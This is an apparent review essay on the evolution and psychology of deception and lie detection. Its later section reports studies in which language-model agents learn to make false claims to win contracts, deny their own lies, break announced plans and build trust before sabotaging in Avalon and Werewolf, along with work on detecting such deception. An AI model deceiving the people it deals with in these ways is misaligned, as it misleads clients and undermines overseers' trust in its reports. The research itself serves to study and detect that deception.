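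A listener therefore learns very little from the impression that someone is lying. If one statement in ten is a lie, an average judge who calls a statement a lie will be right only about 12% of the time.

People may be bad at detecting lies because they rely on the wrong cues or because liars give off too few good ones. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations in a series of meta-analyses. The first covered 66 kinds of behaviour in 153 samples and found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (correlation 0.59). An awkward but honest speaker will therefore often look like a liar. In a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo, described in Science News' *Lie defectives*, participants more often believed liars who seemed credible than truthful people who did not.

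Many people also have mistaken ideas about what gives liars away. Turi (2025), in *Dark Personality and Interpersonal Deception in Prison*, asked 42 Romanian prisoners about signs of lying. About 74% said that liars make less eye contact, although research has found no difference. More accurate beliefs may not help much. *I Told You So!*, a study of 246 people, found that beliefs about verbal cues were related to success at recognising truths but not lies.

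### Whether laboratory lies are a fair test

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that such experiments underestimate how well people detect lies. Lies in the laboratory usually have low stakes, so the liar has little reason to be nervous. The judge is a stranger who does not know how the speaker normally behaves and usually cannot ask questions.

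Most everyday lies are trivial and unplanned, so laboratory lies may resemble them quite well. But one lie about a partner's fidelity or a rival's plans could affect a person's reproductive success more than hundreds of insincere compliments.

Wright, Berry and Bird (2012), in *You can't kid a kidder*, tried to make the test more realistic, noting that fewer than 9% of earlier studies had allowed even moderate interaction between liars and judges. They seated 51 people in small circles and had them compete in a game. Each player first filled in an opinion survey on subjects such as banning smoking in public places. Players then spoke for about 20 seconds at a time, giving their true opinion or arguing for the opposite, depending on a card. The others judged whether the opinion was real. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

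The players were right 54.1% of the time, almost exactly the usual figure. They were more suspicious than most judges and called only 46.7% of statements true, perhaps because they knew everyone was competing to deceive them. Their suspicion helped them recognise 57.1% of lies, but they recognised only 51.1% of truths. In *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*, Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015) repeated the game with 75 other people, who were right 51.5% of the time, not significantly different from guessing.

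Sitting face to face and competing for a prize evidently does not make people good lie detectors. But the game does not fully answer the objection, because the players were strangers, the £50 prize was small compared with what a serious lie can gain, and judges decided after a short speech without cross-examining the speaker.

The players also seem to have missed useful cues. In the 2015 game, people took an average of 5.5 seconds to start speaking when they lied and 4.1 when they told the truth. They spoke for an average of 16.7 seconds when lying and 21.8 when telling the truth. If single statements varied in length no more than the players' averages did, a judge who called the shorter statements lies would have been right about 70% of the time. Single statements vary more than averages, so the real figure would be lower, but probably still above 51.5%.

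Questions can bring out more information. In *Detecting deception*, Vrij and Fisher (2020) report that interview methods based on psychological theory correctly classify 70–75% of liars and truth-tellers. If such a method is equally accurate for both, and one person in ten is lying, a verdict of "lie" is right 21–25% of the time instead of 12%. This higher accuracy supports the claim that ordinary experiments leave out something important. But Vrij and Fisher also say the methods are difficult to teach to practitioners. Trained interviewers' success shows that liars give away usable information, but it doesn't show whether people evolved to extract it.

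Interaction can also help the liar. *Cues to Lying May be Deceptive* reports a game in which speakers chose when to lie. Their behaviour seemed to depend partly on what they thought listeners would expect of a liar. If listeners look for hesitation and fidgeting, a liar can try to speak smoothly and sit still. Liars can respond to a popular detection method within a single conversation, much as a drongo changes its alarm call when the last one fails.

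### Believing by default

Levine (2014) offers a different explanation, truth-default theory, in which people normally presume that others are honest and become suspicious only when something gives them a reason. Levine regards this presumption as adaptive because it makes communication efficient and most messages are honest. In his view, people catch most lies later, from evidence such as a document, a witness or a confession, rather than from the liar's manner.

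Laboratory experiments hide this advantage because usually about half of the statements in them are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this problem in mind. As a rough calculation, if judges kept recognising 47% of lies and 61% of truths whatever the proportion of lies, p, their overall accuracy would be 0.47p + 0.61(1 − p). Someone who believed every statement would be right only about the truths, giving an accuracy of 1 − p.

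| Share of statements that are lies | Accuracy when judging as in the experiments | Accuracy when believing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 20% | 58% | 80% |
| 10% | 60% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% | 95% |

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, but some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose, as in the opening example, that believing a lie does three times as much harm as disbelieving a truth. Even if judging takes no effort, a person with the average judge's error rates then does best by judging each statement only when between about 22% and 28% of statements are lies. Below that range it is better to believe everything, and above it to disbelieve everything. People would therefore seldom benefit from acting on their impressions of strangers, unless they had some other reason to be suspicious.

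Knowing who is speaking can be far more useful. Wright and colleagues cite survey research in which about 5% of people told roughly half of all lies. If these self-reports are accurate, members of that group tell, on average, about 19 times as many lies as other people. People who remember who has lied to them, or ask others about a stranger's reputation, can avoid many lies without reading faces. Siberian jays seem to do something similar when they respond less to alarm calls from neighbours than to those from former group members.

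Truth-default theory explains why people tend to believe others, but it does not fully explain why they are so poor at telling lies from truths. Participants in these experiments know that some of the statements are lies, so they have a reason to suspend their trust. The players in the 2012 game called more than half of the statements lies and were still right only 54% of the time. Their suspicion had mostly raised their threshold for accepting a statement as true.

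Levine has suggested that accuracy is slightly better than chance because a few people are transparent liars. If judges always read 8% of speakers correctly and guessed about the rest, they would be right 54% of the time. This fits the evidence that speakers differ more in how easy they are to read than judges do in how well they read them. But it leaves open why selection has not made people better at reading the other 92%.

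One reason may be that such an ability would add little to what people learn from evidence. If victims eventually catch and punish most serious liars, lies become rarer, and detecting a lie immediately would prevent only the harm done before the liar is caught. Drongos would similarly gain little from detecting cuckoo chicks, because they have already rejected most of the cuckoo eggs. However, discovering a lie after the liar has left with the money may not help the victim, so this explanation works best in small groups whose members meet again.

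Trust may persist even where people have good reason to be wary. *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals* (Dolan, 2025) reports on the published version of Turi's research, in which 80 prisoners and 60 other people played Wright and colleagues' game. Both groups were more likely to judge a statement true than false. The researchers suggest that even prisoners may need some trust in order to cooperate. Prisoners may instead have kept habits they formed before prison, and a single test cannot rule this out.

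### Self-deception as a way past detectors

Trivers's idea that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others depends on detection being good enough to matter. Von Hippel and Trivers argue that a conscious liar gives off cues, such as signs of nervousness or of trying to hide it. Lying also adds cognitive load, because the liar must keep both the truth and the false story in mind and avoid contradictions. Someone who believes the false story has nothing to hide and only one version to remember.

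Self-deception could have other advantages. A person who overestimates their abilities may seem more confident, and others may take that confidence for competence. A victim may also punish what looks like an honest mistake less severely than a lie.

Commentators on the 2011 article objected that if people can hardly detect ordinary lies, liars have little need for self-deception. On average, judges disbelieve 47% of lies and 39% of truths, so a liar who became indistinguishable from an honest speaker would lower the rate of disbelief by only 8 percentage points. If a successful lie brings a benefit G and a failed one brings a penalty L, the average gain is 0.08(G + L) per lie. But the self-deceiver also holds a false belief, which may lead to bad decisions long after the conversation ends.

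Self-deception is more valuable if real victims are much better than laboratory participants at detecting lies. If a liar's friends disbelieved 80% of the liar's lies and still disbelieved 39% of the truths, sounding sincere would be worth 0.41(G + L), about five times its value at laboratory detection rates. The hypothesis therefore depends on von Hippel and Trivers being right that experiments underestimate how well people detect lies.

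Lies may be hard to detect outside the laboratory because people deceive themselves so well, but self-deception cannot explain results like those of the opinion game. A player who has just written down an opinion, and whose card says to argue against it, knows that the speech is a lie, yet such lies are still hard to detect.

The evidence on cognitive load is mixed. Players in both games reported more mental effort, guilt and anxiety when they lied, and took longer to start speaking. In the 2015 game, players whose delay increased less when they lied were harder to catch (correlation 0.24), and the 2012 game showed a similar but non-significant tendency. These results suggest that lying produces a cue that liars benefit from hiding. Brennan and Hutchison (2026), in *The Role of Attentional Control in Deception While Under Cognitive Load*, likewise found that response times were related to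 how accurately others detected lies.

If mental effort gives liars away, increasing that effort should make them slower or easier to catch, but Brennan and Hutchison found no relationship between cognitive load and anything else they measured. The extra load may have been too light to matter, or liars may hesitate for some other reason, such as reluctance. Until someone distinguishes between these explanations, the case that self-deception evolved to remove cognitive load remains weak.

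Wright and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly in 2015 by giving their players a questionnaire that measures a tendency towards self-deception. High scorers were no better at telling lies that others mistook for truths. Others also believed them less, whether they were lying or telling the truth (self-deception scores had a correlation of 0.26 with low credibility). High scorers were less confident when lying, although the hypothesis predicts more confidence.

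This is evidence against one version of the idea, that self-deceptive people are generally better liars. It does not test whether people lie more convincingly when they believe the lie, because the players knew when they were lying. The result for credibility is also fragile. Wright and colleagues compared five personality measures with four measures of performance, and two of the 20 comparisons reached significance, when one would be expected to by chance.

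Wright and colleagues contrast their finding with a classroom study by Lamba and Nityananda, in which people who held a mistaken view of themselves passed it on to others. Nobody in the classroom was lying, so the study is closer to what von Hippel and Trivers had in mind. But a mistaken belief is not necessarily self-deception, which requires people to also have the truth available in some sense and keep it out of awareness. Someone can overestimate their own ability without doing this.

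The distinction matters less for the evolutionary argument than for psychology. If overconfident people gain because others overrate them, selection can favour overconfidence whether or not some part of the mind holds the truth. Overconfidence would then count as deceptive in the broad biological sense. But the benefit would have to outweigh the harm from entering fights and ventures that a realistic person would avoid.

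### Voices that make people sound larger or smaller

A liar can use the same words as an honest speaker, but imitating the voice of a larger person is harder because a voice depends partly on anatomy. The vocal tract, the passage above the voice box, has resonances called formants, which are lower and closer together in a longer tract. Taller people tend to have longer tracts, so formants carry some information about height. Pitch carries almost none among people of the same sex, although listeners associate a deep voice with a large body.

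Pisanski and Reby (2021), in *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size*, used this limit to study deception and detection together. They recorded 20 men and 20 women speaking vowels, first in their natural voices and then while trying to sound physically large and physically small, with the order of these two attempts varied. In the first experiment, 97 listeners estimated the speakers' heights. After that, they judged whether each speaker was using a natural voice, trying to sound larger or trying to sound smaller, so guessing would have been right one time in three.

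| Speakers | Average error in estimated height | Correct detection of the altered voice |
|---|---|---|
| Men trying to sound larger | +3.4 cm | 51% |
| Women trying to sound larger | +1.9 cm | 45% |
| Men trying to sound smaller | −4.3 cm | 49% |
| Women trying to sound smaller | −4.0 cm | 40% |

Listeners could therefore detect many of the altered voices, but those voices had still misled them about height. Their height estimates were furthest off for the voices they later identified as deceptive. They had apparently not used their ability to detect the deception when nobody had mentioned deception.

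A second experiment supports this explanation. Another 98 listeners judged each voice for deception and then immediately estimated the speaker's height. They detected deception about as well as the first group, but altered voices misled them only about half as much. When they caught a speaker trying to sound larger, they mostly corrected for it. Men corrected more than women did when judging other men. The altered voices still misled listeners on average, because listeners missed about half of the deceptions.

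In the first experiment, listeners also underestimated the height of honest speakers they mistook for deceivers, by 2.6 centimetres for men and 1.7 centimetres for women. A listener who discounted every deep voice would therefore underestimate the height of some people who really were tall.

When men exaggerated their size by voice, taller men still tended to sound taller than shorter men. The correlation between actual and estimated height was 0.48 for men's exaggerated voices and 0.44 for their natural ones. If all men exaggerated, a woman could therefore still rank them by height. But a man comparing a rival with himself needs to judge the rival's absolute size, so exaggeration could mislead him and he might retreat from a fight he could win.

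However, listeners cannot correct for exaggeration by subtracting the same few centimetres from everyone. In *Individual differences in vocal size exaggeration*, Belyk, Waters and colleagues (2022) used magnetic resonance imaging to watch speakers reshape their vocal tracts, and found that they differed greatly in how well they could alter their apparent size. Some could hardly do it at all, so a uniform correction would be too large for them and too small for the most skilful.

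Pisanski and Reby regard their results as evidence of a continuing arms race between speakers and listeners. The results show that deception works and that detection reduces its effect. But the listeners heard only recorded vowels and could not see the speakers. In daily life people can usually see how tall someone is, so sounding a few centimetres taller may matter mainly in the dark or at a distance. The experiments also do not show whether sounding taller leads to more offspring.

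### Whether good liars are good detectors

Among humans, the same person sometimes lies and is sometimes lied to, and might use the same abilities to lie and to detect lies. Wright and colleagues point out in *You can't kid a kidder* that psychologists link both lying and lie detection to theory of mind and self-control. If selection improved these abilities because they helped people lie, it would also have made people better at detecting lies.

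Their game allowed a test, since every player both lied and judged. They calculated two d′ scores for each player, one for how well the player separated others' lies from truths and one for how well others separated that player's lies from truths. Players who were better at detecting lies also tended to be better at deceiving others, with a correlation between the two skills of 0.35 in 2012 and 0.47 in the 2015 replication. In the 2012 study, neither skill was related to intelligence, empathy or the ability to identify one's own emotions, though only 31 players took the intelligence test.

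Other researchers have had less consistent results. Semrad, Scott-Parker and Vanags (2022), in *DeceIT and Personality*, found no relationship among 84 Australian students who played a deception game. Turi found a weak link among 60 people outside prison and none among 80 prisoners.

| Study | Participants | Correlation between skill at lying and skill at detecting |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues, 2012 | 51 adults in Britain | 0.35 |
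| Wright and colleagues, 2015 | 75 adults in Britain | 0.47 |
| Semrad and colleagues, 2022 | 84 students in Australia | No relationship found |
| Turi, 2025 | 60 people outside prison in Romania | 0.28 |
| Turi, 2025 | 80 prisoners in Romania | −0.04 |

If the Australian result counts as zero, the average correlation weighted by sample size is about 0.2, which means that skill in one role accounts for only about 4% of the differences in the other. Two older studies, which used no live interaction, also found no significant link, although one came close. The original results may also be less certain than they appear, because a simple correlation treats players as independent even though members of a group judge one another. The link probably exists in some settings, but it is too weak for employers to assume that a former swindler will be good at catching swindlers.

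The prisoners' results are another reason to doubt that assumption. They had presumably met many liars, yet they were worse at detecting lies than people outside prison. Prisoners with more callous, deceitful or aggressive personalities were worse still. Those with earlier convictions did slightly better than the rest, so experience may help a little. Among the British players, a manipulative or psychopathic personality was unrelated to skill at lying or at detecting lies. Players who found lying more acceptable were somewhat better liars, perhaps because they had practised more.

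If lying and detecting lies do share some of their basis, average accuracy reveals little about past selection. Even if both abilities had improved together for a million years, judges might still be right 54% of the time, because accuracy depends on the gap between the two. *How private is private information?*, a study of deception in an economic game, makes the related point that it is unclear how well evolution should have equipped people to detect lies, because it should also have equipped them to lie.

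This argument reconciles the arms-race hypothesis with the poor results, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a strong race and no race could both leave accuracy near 50%. Researchers would need a fixed standard, such as one set of recorded lies judged by people who differ in how much deception they or their ancestors faced.

Another difficulty is that judges differ little in their scores. An earlier analysis by Bond and DePaulo, which Wright and colleagues cite, found no more variation than chance would produce. That would leave selection little to act on. Past selection may have removed the variation, or short tests may be too crude to detect it. Twin studies suggest that the tendency to lie is partly heritable, but they do not show that skill at lying or at detecting lies is heritable.

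### Looking for cheats instead of lies

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, proposed that natural selection favoured a more specialised defence in people, a mental ability to notice cheats, who take benefits without giving anything in return. Noticing cheats differs from detecting lies because a cheat need not say anything false. A victim can identify a cheat by checking what the person took and gave.

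Their main evidence comes from a puzzle invented by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people choose A alone or A and 4.

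In experiments published in 1989, Cosmides gave the puzzle a social meaning. Under one rule, a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In the accompanying story, cassava was a scarce privilege and only married men had tattoos. Participants had to choose which men to check. About three quarters correctly chose the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. With a different story, in which the rule merely described who eats what, only about a quarter chose correctly.

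Cosmides also reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root," to test whether people simply reason better about a vivid story. The logically correct choice was then to check the tattooed man and the man who was not eating cassava. Most participants still chose the cassava eater and the man without a tattoo, the two who might be cheating under the original rule.

Critics accept that the wording makes a large difference, but dispute the explanation. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak argued that people have general rules for reasoning about permission and obligation, which would also apply where nobody is exchanging anything. People also do well with safety rules, such as wearing gloves when cleaning up blood, although someone who breaks one cheats nobody. Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued that success depends on how clearly the story draws attention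 to the case that would break the rule. They improved performance on purely descriptive rules by changing the story to make that case clearer.

Cosmides and Tooby replied that people perform worse when a violation is accidental or brings the violator no benefit, which a general rule about permission would not predict. This supports the idea that people have some sensitivity to cheating, but it doesn't show that the sensitivity comes from an inborn mechanism that evolved for it. People learn about unfairness from early childhood, so we can't tell from adults' answers to a puzzle whether they inherited the sensitivity or learned it.

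The cards in the puzzle also show truthfully who ate cassava and who has a tattoo, so participants only have to decide which facts to check. Someone could do this very well and still believe a cheat who lies about having met the requirement. People may therefore be good at recognising what evidence would expose a cheat but poor at judging honesty from a speaker's manner, which would fit Levine's view that people catch most lies through evidence.

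## Language-model agents selected for winning

Researchers can set up contests between artificial agents and change the rules at will, whereas they cannot rerun human history with more or fewer liars. Many recent experiments use large language models, which are programs that learn to write text from huge amounts of existing text. A model becomes an agent when it has a goal and can act repeatedly to reach it.

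In some of these experiments, "evolution" means that an agent rewrites its own strategy after learning whether it won. This is more like a drongo changing its alarm call than prinia eggs changing over decades. In others, simulated agents copy the strategies of more successful neighbours. The agents don't reproduce in either case, but copying is closer to natural selection because a successful strategy becomes more common and then meets a different mix of opponents.

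### Bidding for a contract

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder, a junior developer, would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other, a senior developer, needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both conditions, so every honest bid has an obvious flaw. A third agent, the client, reads the bids and picks a winner without seeing the bidders' true profiles. A fourth, the auditor, sees the profiles and counts false claims.

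The bidders were six models from 2025, none of which is still current. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played both client and auditor. Two people repeated its work on 50 sessions. They agreed with its choice of winner 96% of the time and largely agreed on which statements were deceptive.

After a session, one of the two bidders learned the result, wrote down why it had won or lost, and rewrote its strategy. It did this only once. In the neutral condition, it could change its strategy in any way. In the honesty-guided condition, its instructions told it to win by being the best option and not to lie, because being caught would ruin its reputation. In the deception-guided condition, its instructions encouraged it to deceive and to put winning above ethics.

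The table shows the main comparison across all 50 scenarios, for bidders whose basic instructions did not mention deception. Each cell gives the figures before and after the revision.

| Bidder | Contracts won | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
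| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

Deception increased in all six models, but it was already common before any of them revised its strategy. On average, the share of turns with a false claim rose from 48% to 63%, while the share of contracts won rose from 6% to 37%. Most of the extra wins may therefore have come from learning to present an offer better, rather than from lying more. The win rates are also hard to interpret because bidders on either side seldom won before the revision, even though the client was instructed to name one of the two. Ying and colleagues do not explain what happened in the other sessions.

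Ying and colleagues compared the three kinds of guidance in a smaller experiment, with three models and ten scenarios, in which all bidders had permission to deceive. Honesty guidance cut the share of Gemini's turns that contained a false claim from 82% to about 40%. But the number of false claims per session rose from 3.7 to more than 5, so Gemini was making more false claims in fewer turns. They interpret this increase as a sign that honest bidders need more elaborate rhetoric, but by their own definition the number counts deceptive claims. Gemini won every contract with this guidance, so a bidder that deceived in fewer turns could still win.

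Ying and colleagues found better evidence that deception has an advantage when they took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every time with deception-guided strategies, while Qwen won 67% of the time with an honesty-guided one. This makes sense because a bidder can promise whatever the client wants in any business, but the best honest offer depends on what the bidder can do.

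Ying and colleagues go further and call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once almost everyone uses it. Their experiment does not test this, because one bidder revised its strategy once, and they did not introduce a few honest bidders into a population of liars to see whether honesty would spread.

### Telling lies from mistakes

Language models also state falsehoods by accident, which researchers call hallucination. These errors are not deception, so Ying and colleagues looked for signs that the false claims were part of a strategy.

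Ying and colleagues first examined what the agents wrote when reflecting on their bids. After neutral revision, Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. They then asked the agents to judge their own statements and compared the answers with the auditor's. In the neutral and honesty-guided conditions, the agents admitted that every statement the auditor had marked as deceptive was deceptive. After deception guidance, Gemini admitted this for only 67% of such statements and Qwen for 70%. Ying and colleagues describe this as self-deception, but a denial by an agent ordered to win at all costs could be another false statement.

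A model's explanation of its own behaviour may be a plausible story made up afterwards, so a plan written before the act is better evidence. *When Agents Lie* reports on three models that announced what they would do in repeated games and wrote private plans. In the games with the most deception, more than 90% of the announcements that the models broke already contradicted their private plans. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so the rules of a contest evidently matter as much as the model.

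### Whether the victims could adapt

In the bidding experiment, the client did not adapt. It kept no memory of earlier contracts, never discovered that the website would be late, and lost nothing by choosing a liar. The rival bidder did not revise its strategy either. The experiment therefore shows what deceivers do when their victims cannot respond, as when a cuckoo's host accepts every egg. It cannot show whether harm to victims leads to better detection.

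Scepticism can appear when both sides learn. *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind* simulated a buyer whose choices reveal its preferences to a seller. Both were programs that learned from rewards and could reason about each other's beliefs, though they were simpler than language models. Buyers learned to choose in ways that hid what they wanted, and sellers learned to distrust what the choices seemed to reveal.

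In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) gave language-model agents a similar opportunity in the game Avalon. A few "evil" players, most of whom know one another, try to sabotage missions, while the "good" majority tries to work out whom to send. All the agents used GPT-5.1, a 2025 model. Roles changed at random between games, and everyone learned at the end of each game who had been evil. Some agents could carry notes about the other players into the next game.

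Evil players won 48 of 60 games without memory of earlier games and 40 of 60 with it. The drop is consistent with memory helping victims, but a difference this size could easily be chance. Memory also created reputations that deceivers could exploit. In one long series, the players with the best reputations after 20 games joined about 46% more missions in the next 30 than those with the worst, even though a good reputation didn't predict which side a player would be on next. Some agents recognised this risk and warned against relying on past games.

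Agents with more time to reason were also more patient deceivers. Evil players let early missions succeed, apparently to gain trust, in 9 of 12 games with medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 other five-player games with low effort. The samples are small, and Ellawela gave both sides the extra time, so the experiment does not show whether reasoning helps deceivers more than detectors.

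Practice also helped deceivers in an informal sabotage game. Tekofsky reports in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that only two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, deceived the other agents, both on their second attempt, after learning from earlier attempts. A DeepSeek model became suspicious of everyone, including honest agents.

### How well models catch liars

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) tested whether players recognised particular lies, which wins and losses do not show. It recorded judgements of individual statements in 100 games of Werewolf, which resembles Avalon. Two werewolves secretly kill other players at night, and by day everyone debates whom to expel. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other agents judged it. Werewolves won 70 games, villagers won 10, and 20 had no winner.

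The published counts imply that observers caught 57% of the statements that speakers had labelled deceptive and wrongly flagged 44% of the others. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.3, only slightly better than the 0.2 for people judging strangers. The observers were right in 57% of their judgements, but calling every statement deceptive would have been right in 72%, the share of judgements that concerned deceptive statements. Agarwal and colleagues report lower summary figures, with 48% of deceptive statements caught and 52% accuracy.

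These results need caution because speakers labelled their own statements. Villagers called 71% of theirs deceptive, often because they had hedged or held something back. Observers flagged 58% of omissions and 40% of fabrications, which contradicts the conclusion by Agarwal and colleagues that omissions escape notice more easily. The model that played is not named, so nobody can tell how far the results apply to newer ones. More encouragingly, average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% during a game, while suspicion of ordinary villagers stayed near 45%.

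*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared models with people as deceivers in Mafia, an older name for much the same game. The detector, GPT-4-Turbo, read transcripts of 35 games between GPT-4o agents and 28 games between people, and had to name the two mafia members in each. It named at least one correctly in 52% of its attempts on the model games, compared with 38% expected from guessing, and in 59% on the human games, compared with 40%. It named both in 8% of attempts on the model games and 13% on the human games.

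Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive better than people, but the evidence is weak. By the fourth day of play, humans were no longer caught more often than models. The detector found at least one culprit in 78% of model games and 63% of human ones, though few games lasted that long. Model games also averaged almost 30,000 words and human games about 430, so the detector may have done worse on model games for reasons unrelated to the quality of the lies. Both models were also old by 2026, since GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024.

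Newer models can do considerably better. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 250 games of Avalon and used most of them to train Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. The model learned to identify the two evil players from the game's history and discussion. They compared it with much larger models on 25 games left out of its training.

| Detector | Games in which it named both evil players and nobody else |
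|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 6 or 12 of 25, depending on the prompt |
| Qwen3-8B after the most successful training | 18 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 of 25 |

Guessing would succeed in about four games. Detection is clearly possible, but language models wrote the discussions using assigned tactics and may have left patterns that human liars would not. When Saad and colleagues tested the trained detectors on 20 games between people, all of them judged individual rounds better than the untrained model, but their final verdicts were not consistently better.

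The evil players in those games also could not respond to the detector. Ying and colleagues let deceivers adapt to a fixed client, and Saad and colleagues let a detector adapt to fixed deceivers. In both cases the side that could adapt improved, but this gives little evidence about which side would lead if both kept adapting. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that models get better at deceiving faster than they get better at detecting deception, but a study of one unnamed model cannot test that. Researchers could save every generation of deceivers and detectors from a longer contest and play old ones against new ones. This would resemble the comparison of old and recent prinia eggs, except that the old deceivers and detectors could still compete.

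### An arms race in theory of mind

Simulations that replace conversation with simple rules can follow such a contest for much longer. Ştefan Sarkadi's *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) simulated societies of deceivers and investigators with different levels of theory of mind. At the first level, an agent represents what another believes. At the second, it also represents what the other thinks about its own beliefs, so it can consider what the other wants it to believe.

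Sarkadi found that investigators had to reason one level above deceivers to dominate them. This led to a cycle in which each side gained from reasoning more deeply than the other. In Heller and Mohlin's model, by contrast, a stable population in most games has only the lowest level of cognitive ability. The two results are compatible if Sarkadi's societies never settle into a stable state. Among people the escalation might stop early, since behavioural research cited by Saad and colleagues suggests that humans mostly reason at the first or second level.

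A victim may not need to match the deceiver's reasoning, however. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated victims that could notice when another agent's behaviour did not fit any kind of agent they could imagine. In one game, a sender repeatedly proposed how to split some money, and neither player got anything if the receiver refused. A receiver that noticed something odd stopped trusting its beliefs about the sender and began to refuse offers, without needing to understand the trick.

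The threat of refusal made manipulation less rewarding, and the splits became fairer. Babblers defend themselves similarly by responding less to a repeated alarm call, even when they hear nothing wrong with it. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a sender with deeper reasoning could learn what the victim considers normal and stay within it, but doing so leaves less room for exploitation. They also note that an oversensitive victim would see deception where there was none.

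### Truth-tellers and investigators on networks

Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, found that adding honest agents to a population can make deception more common. They simulated 900 agents, each of which was a deceiver, a truth-teller or an investigator. Truth-tellers and investigators are both honest, but only investigators check what others tell them. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models.

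The payoffs measure how much better one agent does than its partner, so one side's gain is always the other's loss. A successful deception is worth β = 0.5, deceiving takes effort θ, and investigating takes effort γ = 0.25. A deceiver gains β − θ from a truth-teller and γ − θ from an investigator. A truth-teller gains γ from an investigator because it doesn't spend effort on checking. Two agents of the same kind gain nothing from each other.

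| Effort used in deceiving (θ) | Deceiver's gain from a truth-teller | Deceiver's gain from an investigator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Deceivers beat both |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | −0.15 | Each strategy beats one and loses to one |
| 0.6 | −0.10 | −0.35 | Truth-tellers beat both |

The middle row is a game of rock-paper-scissors, in which deceivers replace truth-tellers, investigators replace deceivers, and truth-tellers replace investigators. If everyone met everyone else, the three strategies would do equally well in a population of 50% deceivers, 30% truth-tellers and 20% investigators.

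In the simulations, each agent added up its payoffs from its neighbours and tended to copy a neighbour that had done better. Song and colleagues then fixed some agents as truth-tellers or as investigators and counted strategies among the rest. They used three arrangements: a square grid, a population in which everyone met everyone, and a network in which a few hubs had many more connections than other agents. The table gives the largest effect they highlight in each, with the share of fixed agents that produced it.

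| Arrangement | Deceivers when some agents always tell the truth | Truth-tellers when some agents always investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 85% (13% fixed) | 66% (29% fixed) |
| Everyone meets everyone | 70% (30% fixed) | 80% (20% fixed) |
| Network with hubs | 89% (2% fixed) | 74% (1% fixed) |

Agents fixed to always tell the truth give deceivers a permanent supply of victims, whereas ordinary truth-tellers would become rarer as deceivers exploited them. Fixed investigators instead limit deceivers, which lets other agents enjoy the benefits of honesty without checking anything themselves. Adding fixed agents beyond the best number weakened the effect, because some strategies died out and the cycle stopped.

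Song and colleagues also report that penalties for exposed deceivers did not end the cycles or make truth-telling stable. This result does not show that real penalties would fail, because their formula multiplies the deceiver's payoff against an investigator by 1 − ε, where ε is the supposed penalty. With θ at 0.4, raising ε from 0 to 0.8 shrinks the deceiver's loss from 0.15 to 0.03.

The investigators in this model also never make mistakes. Suppose instead that an investigator recognises only a share h of deceivers, and that each one it misses gains the usual β. It then beats deceivers on average only if

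θ − γ − (1 − h)β > 0,

which means that h must exceed 70% with the values in the middle row. The observers in the Werewolf games caught 57% of deceptive statements. The payoffs are arbitrary, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but investigators as unreliable as those observers might feed deception instead of suppressing it.

Song and colleagues report that Sarkadi and Lewis (2024), in *The Triangles of Dishonesty*, found deception to be evolutionarily stable only when agents care about doing better than others, not when they care only about their own payoffs. An agent that wants to beat its partner benefits from the partner's loss, so it may deceive even when it gains little or nothing. The network study used this competitive version of the game, so its results may not hold where agents care only about their own payoffs.

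The bidding experiment was competitive in the same sense, since only one bidder could win each contract. Natural selection also rewards relative success, but usually relative to a whole population. An animal that harms one of ten thousand competitors hardly improves its standing unless it also gets a meal or a mate. Deception that mainly hurts a rival should therefore be more common in small groups and in contests with a single prize. Researchers who keep only the winners of head-to-head contests are selecting for this kind of deception.

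## Designing detectors of deception

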